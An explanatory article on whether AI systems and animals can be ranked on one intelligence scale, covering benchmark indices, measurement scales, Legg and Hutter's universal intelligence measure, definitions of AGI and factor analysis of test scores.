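# The assumption of a single intelligence ranking in takeoff arguments, capability evaluations and compute thresholds

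## What it means to rank minds on a single scale

A single ranking of intelligence orders systems so that, of any two, one is at least as intelligent as the other. People rely on such a ranking when they call one animal smarter than another, as do writers on artificial intelligence (AI) when they place programs below, at or above "human level", or call a machine far above it a superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the "linear model" of intelligence and think that discussions of AI progress often assume it.

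The assumption appears in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Anyone who plots that explosion as a curve has to treat intelligence as a single quantity. Limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, involve a similar idea when regulators treat a higher number as a sign of a more capable and therefore more dangerous system. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as help with a biological weapon. The assumption can enter here too, when someone skips the test and infers the result from the model's overall ranking.

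### How developers build and test language models

Most of the AI systems in these debates are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Each is built around a neural network containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds an enormous amount of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network's parameters to make that word slightly more probable. Over a huge number of repetitions, the network learns to predict text well and picks up grammar, facts and programming. Pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text that the developer held back from training, so lower is better.

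Developers then post-train the model, typically by showing it examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check grades each attempt, and the training program makes highly graded behavior more likely. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work to make a model act as its developers intend) as the investments behind the model of that name.

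Post-training can improve some abilities more than others, since it rewards whatever the graders can check. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be an example. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom": it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rate the model at the top of their own test but find it unpleasant to work with, which they attribute to very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor example answers. They are guessing at the cause from outside OpenAI, but there is better support for the complaint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the release that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work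 with.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, uses FrontierCode 2.0 in its ratings. This benchmark has 132 programming tasks from real software projects. The grade depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks, and a model passes a task only if it passes all of its tests.

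A benchmark score is imperfect evidence of an ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model to the test. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model its tasks and carries out its actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the test-maker's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

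### Dominance, partial orders and indices

Suppose three systems take tests of mathematics, coding and planning, each scored out of ten. The last two columns show each system's average score, first with equal weights and then with mathematics counting for half and coding and planning for a quarter each.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Planning | Equal weights | Mathematics counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
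| A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.50 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 | 4.50 |

B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Here B is one point better on all three, so every weighted average puts it one point ahead. We can therefore rank B above C without deciding whether mathematics matters more than planning.

The order of A and B, by contrast, depends on how much the judge values each skill, and it can change even if the systems stay the same. B ranks higher with equal weights, and A ranks higher when mathematics counts for half. If coding and planning split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the share of mathematics passes 5/13, or about 38%.

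Someone who ranks the three by dominance alone can put B above C and can say nothing about where A belongs, because A beats both of the others at mathematics and loses to both at planning. That is a partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. A total order, which is another name for a single ranking, leaves none. (Mathematicians usually reserve the term for orderings without ties, but a ranking of minds can allow them.)

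An unranked pair differs from a tie, though the two are easy to confuse. When two systems tie, any small improvement to one puts it ahead. But if A's planning score rises from 2 to 3, A still beats B at mathematics and loses to it at coding and planning, so the pair stays unranked.

A composite index combines the scores from many tests into one number by weighting or fitting them. Any two numbers can be compared, so every index produces a single ranking, however different the systems are. An index therefore can't be evidence that minds can be ranked on a single scale. It would be better evidence if many reasonable indices, with different tests and weights, put the same systems in the same order.

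The leading AI models rank differently on different benchmarks. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from October 2026, combines nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. At its launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but six different models led at least one benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode and trailed it by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each of those two benchmarks carries 15% of the weight. Moving FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by about 1.2 points in GPT-6 Astra's favor, slightly more than the published gap.

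The newer models from the same two companies also rank differently depending on the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the index overall and on CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics questions on which GPT-6.2 Astra is second. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher on GDPx, a composite that Kan and colleagues built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, with 19.3% to Claude Fable 5.2's 16.4%.

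Kan and colleagues also published a second leaderboard. It leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting the task, and gives partial credit for incomplete work. They think one can argue that either version is the correct one, though an OpenAI model tops both. So before choosing weights, anyone ranking models has to decide whether a refusal counts as a lack of ability.

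### What the numbers on a scale can mean

Even a perfect single ranking would not show how much one system exceeds another. The usual terms for discussing this come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who described four levels of measurement in a 1946 article in *Science*, according to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*. The lowest level, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, so only the other three can express a ranking.

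An ordinal scale gives only order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of the classification, gives mineral hardness as an example. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal steps mean equal differences. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

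An average is meaningful only if the distances between scores are meaningful, as well as their order. Suppose the mathematics test in the example is ordinal, so that any relabeling that keeps the systems in the same order is as good as the original. If the test-maker relabels A's 9 as a 12, A is still first in mathematics, B second and C third, but with equal weights A's average rises to 6.33 and overtakes B's 5.67. B still dominates C under any such relabeling, so dominance is a much safer basis for a claim than an average when nobody knows how much difference in ability a point represents.

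The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite from the research group Epoch AI, is meant to be an interval scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains the method. Epoch AI estimates a general ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by fitting all the results together. The expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

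A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steep slope means a little more ability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI then fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the curve chosen to relate ability to score. A different curve could space the same models differently.

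Ratios between ECI scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. That is 44 points, or 34%, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had placed its two reference models at 30 and 50, the gap would still be 44 points, but the newer model's score would be about two and a half times the older one's.

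Claims about the speed of progress have the same problem. If a measure of intelligence only ranks systems, an analyst can stretch its axis until the same history looks linear, exponential or as if it is leveling off. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and saying that intelligence has doubled requires a ratio scale. According to Epoch AI, for example, a 5-point gain on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon reported by the evaluation group METR when the ECI launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. While that relationship held, steady progress on the ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

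Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users ignore the early criticisms and several decades of work on data analysis. Much of the dispute is about which statistical methods researchers may use. The warning against reading ratios into a scale with an arbitrary zero does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

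### A dog, a crow, a chimpanzee and a calculator

Animals are the traditional test of the idea. In an essay discussed in a New Atlantis commentary, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent, and says that science has no evidence for such a ranking. According to the commentary, dogs respond to human tone of voice, facial expression and gesture with an acuity that chimpanzees wholly lack, while many birds, especially crows, use tools in ways that dogs cannot. It concludes that asking which of the three is more intelligent is "not really a meaningful question".

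The example supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. It relies on observations rather than measurements, and it probably overstates the contrast between dogs and chimpanzees. If the observations are broadly right, neither the dog nor the crow dominates the other, and the same is true of the dog and the chimpanzee. The crow and the chimpanzee both use tools, so we would need evidence about other abilities to tell whether one dominates the other. The question does have an answer once someone specifies a purpose; a shepherd, for example, has good reason to prefer the dog.

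A pocket calculator beats every person at arithmetic, so no person dominates it, and a strict partial order based on dominance alone leaves the two unranked. Almost everyone would still call the person more intelligent, and a weighted average suggests why. If the calculator scores 10 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, and a person scores 4 for arithmetic and 5 for everything else, the calculator comes out ahead only if arithmetic makes up more than 5/11 (about 45%) of the total weight. Hardly anyone would weight it so heavily. For the dog and the crow, sensible judges could easily choose weights that put either animal ahead.

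An unranked pair should therefore worry a defender of single rankings much more if the order of the two minds changes under weights that reasonable people hold than if it changes only under eccentric ones.

### One thing, correlated abilities, one useful number

People often conflate three claims when they argue about AI: that intelligence is one thing, that abilities correlate, and that one number is good enough for a given decision. A person can accept any one of them and doubt the others.

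The claim that intelligence is one thing means that a single capacity causes performance on very different tasks, so raising it would improve performance on all of them. We would expect high scores across many tests if this were true, but other explanations also predict them.

Abilities correlate when, across a population, systems that do well at one task tend to do well at others. The commentary in The New Atlantis grants in a postscript that this is true of people, and accepts that IQ tests have predictive power, but still denies that intelligence is a single dimension. These positions are consistent because a general factor, a statistical variable that accounts for the shared variation in many test scores, summarizes a correlation without revealing its cause. Among AI models, the cause could lie partly outside the model. A company with more money can buy more chips, better data and more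 engineers, and so improve its model's mathematics and coding together even if the two abilities have little in common inside the network.

Correlation is also more informative about pairs of models that are far apart than about close ones. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best open-weight models at the time, by 46% to 28% on FrontierCode and by 59% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. No weighting of those two benchmarks would reverse that order. The choice of benchmark does decide which model is ahead among the leaders, where a few points separate one model from the next.

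Whether one number is good enough depends on who is using it and how much a mistake would matter. An index is enough for someone who only wants to know which dozen models are worth trying, but it can mislead a buyer with a particular job in mind. Lee broke the ECI down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A firm choosing a model to write software would have picked the weaker one if it had relied on the overall score. The problem is worse for specialized systems. Epoch AI warns that a model can be very capable within its own field and still receive a low ECI.

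Even a correct ranking is not enough for decisions that depend on an absolute level of performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

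## Whether intelligence and human level can be defined as one quantity

Anyone who builds an index from a dozen benchmarks has to defend that choice of benchmarks. One ambitious way to avoid this is to score a system on every possible task, which Legg and Hutter (2007) attempted in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed that idea as an equation.

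### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

An agent, in this setting, is anything that acts and gets feedback. At each step it takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent does well. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can a maze. The only conditions are that a computer program could generate the environment's behavior, chance events included, and that the total reward can't exceed 1. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

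Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

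There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that an agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. IQ tests also reward this preference. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

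The resulting order looks sensible in simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses the most obvious patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it excels only at chess, which has a fairly long description and therefore a small weight. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, and versions that remember more or plan further ahead score higher than that. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people belong, and suggest that some learning programs might not be far behind people, since much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses. But every agent gets a number, so anyone who knew the numbers could compare any two agents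 on what Legg and Hutter call a "single scale".

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate it and noted that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. That alone is not a strong objection, since a quantity can exist even if we can only estimate it.

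The choice of weights is a bigger problem. Some critics have cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no strategy beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter answer that their measure doesn't weight problems equally. They are right, but the ranking then depends heavily on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for their formula.

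### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many of these. Switching from one to another changes the complexity of every environment by at most some fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore a constant like that, but in this formula it is part of an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

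A much smaller difference between machines can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose only two environments matter, and agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.1 and 0.9. On one machine the environments take 3 and 5 bits to describe, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and X scores about 0.116 and Y about 0.041. On another machine the description lengths are swapped, so the two agents' scores are swapped too.

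Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, without this restriction, an AIXI built for one machine can get close to the lowest possible score on another.

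The proof uses an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and gives the maximum reward to an agent that begins with any other action. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. In a related construction, the environment penalizes any departure from a chosen way of behaving. This can make any computable agent score almost as high as possible, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective".

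Leike and Hutter agree with the possible objection that these machines are unnatural. A good account of what makes a machine natural would settle the ranking, but they knew of none. Markus Müller had tried to find one in 2010 by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution over machines that he sought doesn't exist. Requiring a machine that a standard one can simulate with a short program doesn't help, since someone then has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and points to extra exploration as a remedy. That would improve the agent without making the scale any less arbitrary.

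Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so ranking agents by dominance instead of weights also fails. If one agent does better than another in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point, and someone can write an environment that rewards the second agent's choice and punishes the first's. Even AIXI does not dominate an agent that does nothing. Anyone who wants a ranking, even a partial one, has to leave out some environments or decide how much each one counts.

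### Choosing the goals and their weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but reach the opposite conclusion. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list them or weigh them against each other. They imagine someone who sorts mental tasks into types, weights each type, tests a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for incompetence at anything important. This scoring method, which they call Model X, might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

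They also object that the usual lists of tasks favor people. Humans can achieve their goals in only a small range of places, not in the deep sea or interstellar space. We cannot sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. If we put a language model's server in a desert without power and conclude that the model lacks intelligence, they write, we may be as unfair as a dolphin that blames us for doing badly in the sea.

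This is a good argument against the idea that abilities have natural weights, and Leike and Hutter's theorems support it. It is less conclusive about particular comparisons, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't build Models X and Y, and two plausible models may agree about some pairs. For example, no sensible model ranks a pocket calculator above a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, and only data can show how weak the correlations are.

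One reply is that the same argument would rule out machines larger than humans, though a freight train is obviously larger than a person. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post, takes this reply from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper. In the satirical version, "larger" might mean taller, heavier or greater in volume. People vary on all of these, there are infinitely many other measures, and any machine will supposedly exceed us on some and fall short on others.

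The joke works because a train is bigger than a person by every measure anyone cares about, so nobody has to decide how much each measure counts. A giraffe and a hippopotamus are harder to rank, since the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is usually heavier. A zookeeper needs to know an animal's height to plan a doorway and its weight to choose a truck.

That suggests a second reply, that the purpose of a ranking can determine its weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a similar view, that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But anyone who uses a ranking for a purpose it wasn't made for needs a reason to think that rankings for the two purposes would agree.

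AGI Friday aims to judge whether AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. The post grants that chimpanzees beat humans at a few specific things, but argues that this stops mattering once humans can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the Moon. That is a reasonable way to rank species by their power over the world, but a poor way to choose someone for a particular job. Kenny Easwaran, a professor who helped with the argument, still disagrees on one point. He expects AI systems, however skilled they become, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and really are bad for them, and he thinks a system with very big plans will run into some of these weaknesses. He still sees a danger to humanity, but thinks it will probably look stranger than most depictions of it.

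### Realists, pluralists and a proposal to measure generality instead

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to two views of what intelligence is. Realists believe that one computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's formula as an example. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many different processes, that we can understand each one only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. Many researchers hold views between these two.

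Realists and pluralists about intelligence can interpret the same evidence differently, so new data may not settle their disagreement. The desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has traveled, a method that would fail badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that it is the same problem only in the analyst's description. Similarly, when larger language models improve smoothly on many tasks, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at optimizing for their own benchmarks.

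Oldenburg and colleagues note that even realists need not believe that all systems fall on one line, because different systems might be optimal under different resource limits. They also acknowledge a problem with full pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, so does every surviving species, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Full pluralism also seems to rule out some harmless comparisons, such as the claim that a new model does everything its predecessor did, but better.

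Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest asking how general a model is rather than how intelligent it is. They first define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which doesn't require believing in a hidden capacity called intelligence. But like Legg and Hutter's formula, theirs multiplies performance on each task by a weight and adds up the results. The weights here come from the distribution of tasks, which someone still has to choose.

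Dhar and colleagues note that an average can mislead, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add a measure of generality, which is one divided by the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. A model counts as more general if its successes are concentrated on easier tasks and drop off sharply after that. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores about 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43, even though it solves everything the first does and more. Generality in this sense can therefore supplement a measure of ability but can't replace it.

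### Human level as a point on the scale

Arguments about takeoff often mark human level on a line of intelligence and ask what happens when AI reaches it. The best-known picture of this line comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts with animals such as mice and chimpanzees and extends far beyond people, with the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. We tend to imagine those two near opposite ends. An AI that moved along Yudkowsky's line at a steady pace would spend a long time below the village idiot and then pass Einstein very soon after, so people who expected it to spend years within the human range would get little warning.

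The claim that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small requires more than a ranking. It requires meaningful distances, or at least a forecast of how long AI will take to cross the gap. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from the level of weak club players in the late 1960s to Deep Blue's win over the world champion in 1997. AI also reaches the human range at different times in different abilities, so there may be no single moment when it crosses that range. AGI Friday defends a single line of intelligence as a simplification and concludes that the speed of the crossing matters less than the eventual arrival of AI more capable than humanity. This weaker claim does not depend on distances along the line.

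The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, thinks the usual sequence from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence leaves out a likely kind of AI. She uses "strict AGI" for the standard idea of AGI, a system that behaves like a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. A "savant system" falls short of that standard in some abilities and exceeds it in at least one. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems, and notes that even after their weaknesses were fixed, they would have to be "dumbed down" to match an ordinary person. Strict AGI may therefore never arrive, and anyone who waits for it as a warning of superintelligence could be unprepared.

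Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence had a single scale, a system could pass through human level overall without ever resembling a human. They compare this to climbers who take different paths up a mountain but must all pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit. However, they doubt that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### Average, minimum and dominance

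Definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence combine abilities in different ways, and some do not need a single scale. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Applying this definition means listing the tasks and counting those on which the system at least matches humans. That works for comparing a system with a fixed human standard, but "better at most tasks" may not rank systems against each other. Suppose system P scores 3, 2 and 1 in mathematics, coding and planning, system Q scores 1, 3 and 2, and system R scores 2, 1 and 3. Q beats P on two of the three tasks, R beats Q on two, and P beats R on two, so the ranking goes in a circle.

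AGI Friday defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than humans. This is a minimum rule, because the AI's weakest ability relative to humans decides the result. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is close to dominance, which means being better in every domain, but it allows a few exceptions. I. J. Good's earlier definition of an ultraintelligent machine allowed none. Dominance requires a list of domains but no weights for combining them into one score. A person who rejects single rankings can therefore consistently believe that superintelligence is possible and would be superior to human intelligence. The exceptions could still matter a great deal if an AI's plans depended on one of them.

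Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use an average. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure progress toward it, they take ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100. The published profiles of two OpenAI models, both now well behind the frontier, are as follows:

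| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in three, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But how close GPT-5 came to human level depends on how the scores are combined. The next table applies three rules to the same scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 on long-term memory storage and nothing else had changed.

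| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The average put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, and better memory would have raised that score only slightly. The geometric mean put it at zero, but a modest improvement in one domain would have taken it more than halfway. Under all three rules, a model reaches 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain, because no domain can score above 10. The definition of AGI is therefore a minimum rule, and the average only measures how far a model is from meeting it.

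Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, whose total score is 58%. He replaces any zero with one millionth of full marks, which keeps the geometric mean from being zero. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. On the profile above, one millionth gives about 15%, while 1% of full marks gives 39%. Fourati prefers an index that averages over a range of rules, from the ordinary average to much stricter ones, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the version. But percentages on such different scales could easily be similar by coincidence.

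Anyone who applies a stricter rule for combining scores also has to decide whether to apply it within domains as well as across them, because each domain score is itself a total. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that using a geometric mean within this domain would reduce the score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every skill counted equally.

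The theory behind the list of domains doesn't settle these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, considers it a strength that the ten-domain structure comes from earlier psychology, because a developer can't pass by picking the domains that suit its model. But it treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests to AI as separate, later decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable.

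Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that scores 90% on speed but cannot store new long-term memories still gets 9 points for its speed, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Using the lowest score as the overall score errs in the opposite direction. A deaf mathematician might score zero on auditory processing and would then be rated as having no general intelligence.

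The right rule for combining scores on separate abilities depends partly on how far one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which favors a score closer to the minimum than the average. They also say developers work around missing memory by giving a model very long texts to read at once. If that worked well, a zero for memory storage would matter less and the average would be a better guide. But they think it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Lack of memory may therefore matter much more when a model runs a long project than when it answers short questions.

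*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by people who co-authored the definition, says that a precise specification at least gives people a starting point for arguing about the same thing. This one does, and it also shows readers which weights they disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading, since a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile with the total.

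## How far one factor explains the test scores of people and AI models

Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the weights for their ten domains, but psychologists can derive weights from test scores using factor analysis. They use it to identify a small number of hidden variables that would account for the pattern of scores across many tests. If one variable accounts for most of the pattern, that is a reason to rank people or models by it.

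### From a table of scores to a single factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests use different units, so the analyst first rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. A negative correlation means that models good at one test tend to be bad at the other. The correlation matrix is a grid of these numbers. Here is one for three imaginary tests:

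| | Mathematics | Coding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Planning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variation. Here the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.60 for coding and 0.54 for planning, and the component's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 2.34. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3, and the first component accounts for 2.34/3, or 78%, of it. A second component, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for 15%, and a third for the remaining 7%.

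This percentage is mostly the average correlation in another form. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, then

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in their scores. With four uncorrelated tests it still explains 25%, so a high share is weaker evidence of a common factor when there are only a few tests.

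Factor analysis in the strict sense splits each score into a common part, shared with other tests, and a part specific to that test, which includes luck. It analyzes only the common part. Some studies therefore report the share of total variance that one factor explains, while others report the share of common variance, and the two figures are not comparable.

Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep any component that accounts for more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. Analysts generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep a component only if it accounts for more variance than the component of the same rank in nearly all the random tables.

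### Spearman's finding and its rival explanations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold. He proposed that a single variable, g, explains it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes the evidence since then. A single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have built separate sets of tests to measure different abilities, and the general factors from those sets correlate above 0.95 with one another. The general factor also predicts job performance, education and health.

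The finding has held up very well, but researchers still disagree about how to explain it. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested that it reflects processing speed or a particular brain network. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a single underlying cause, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

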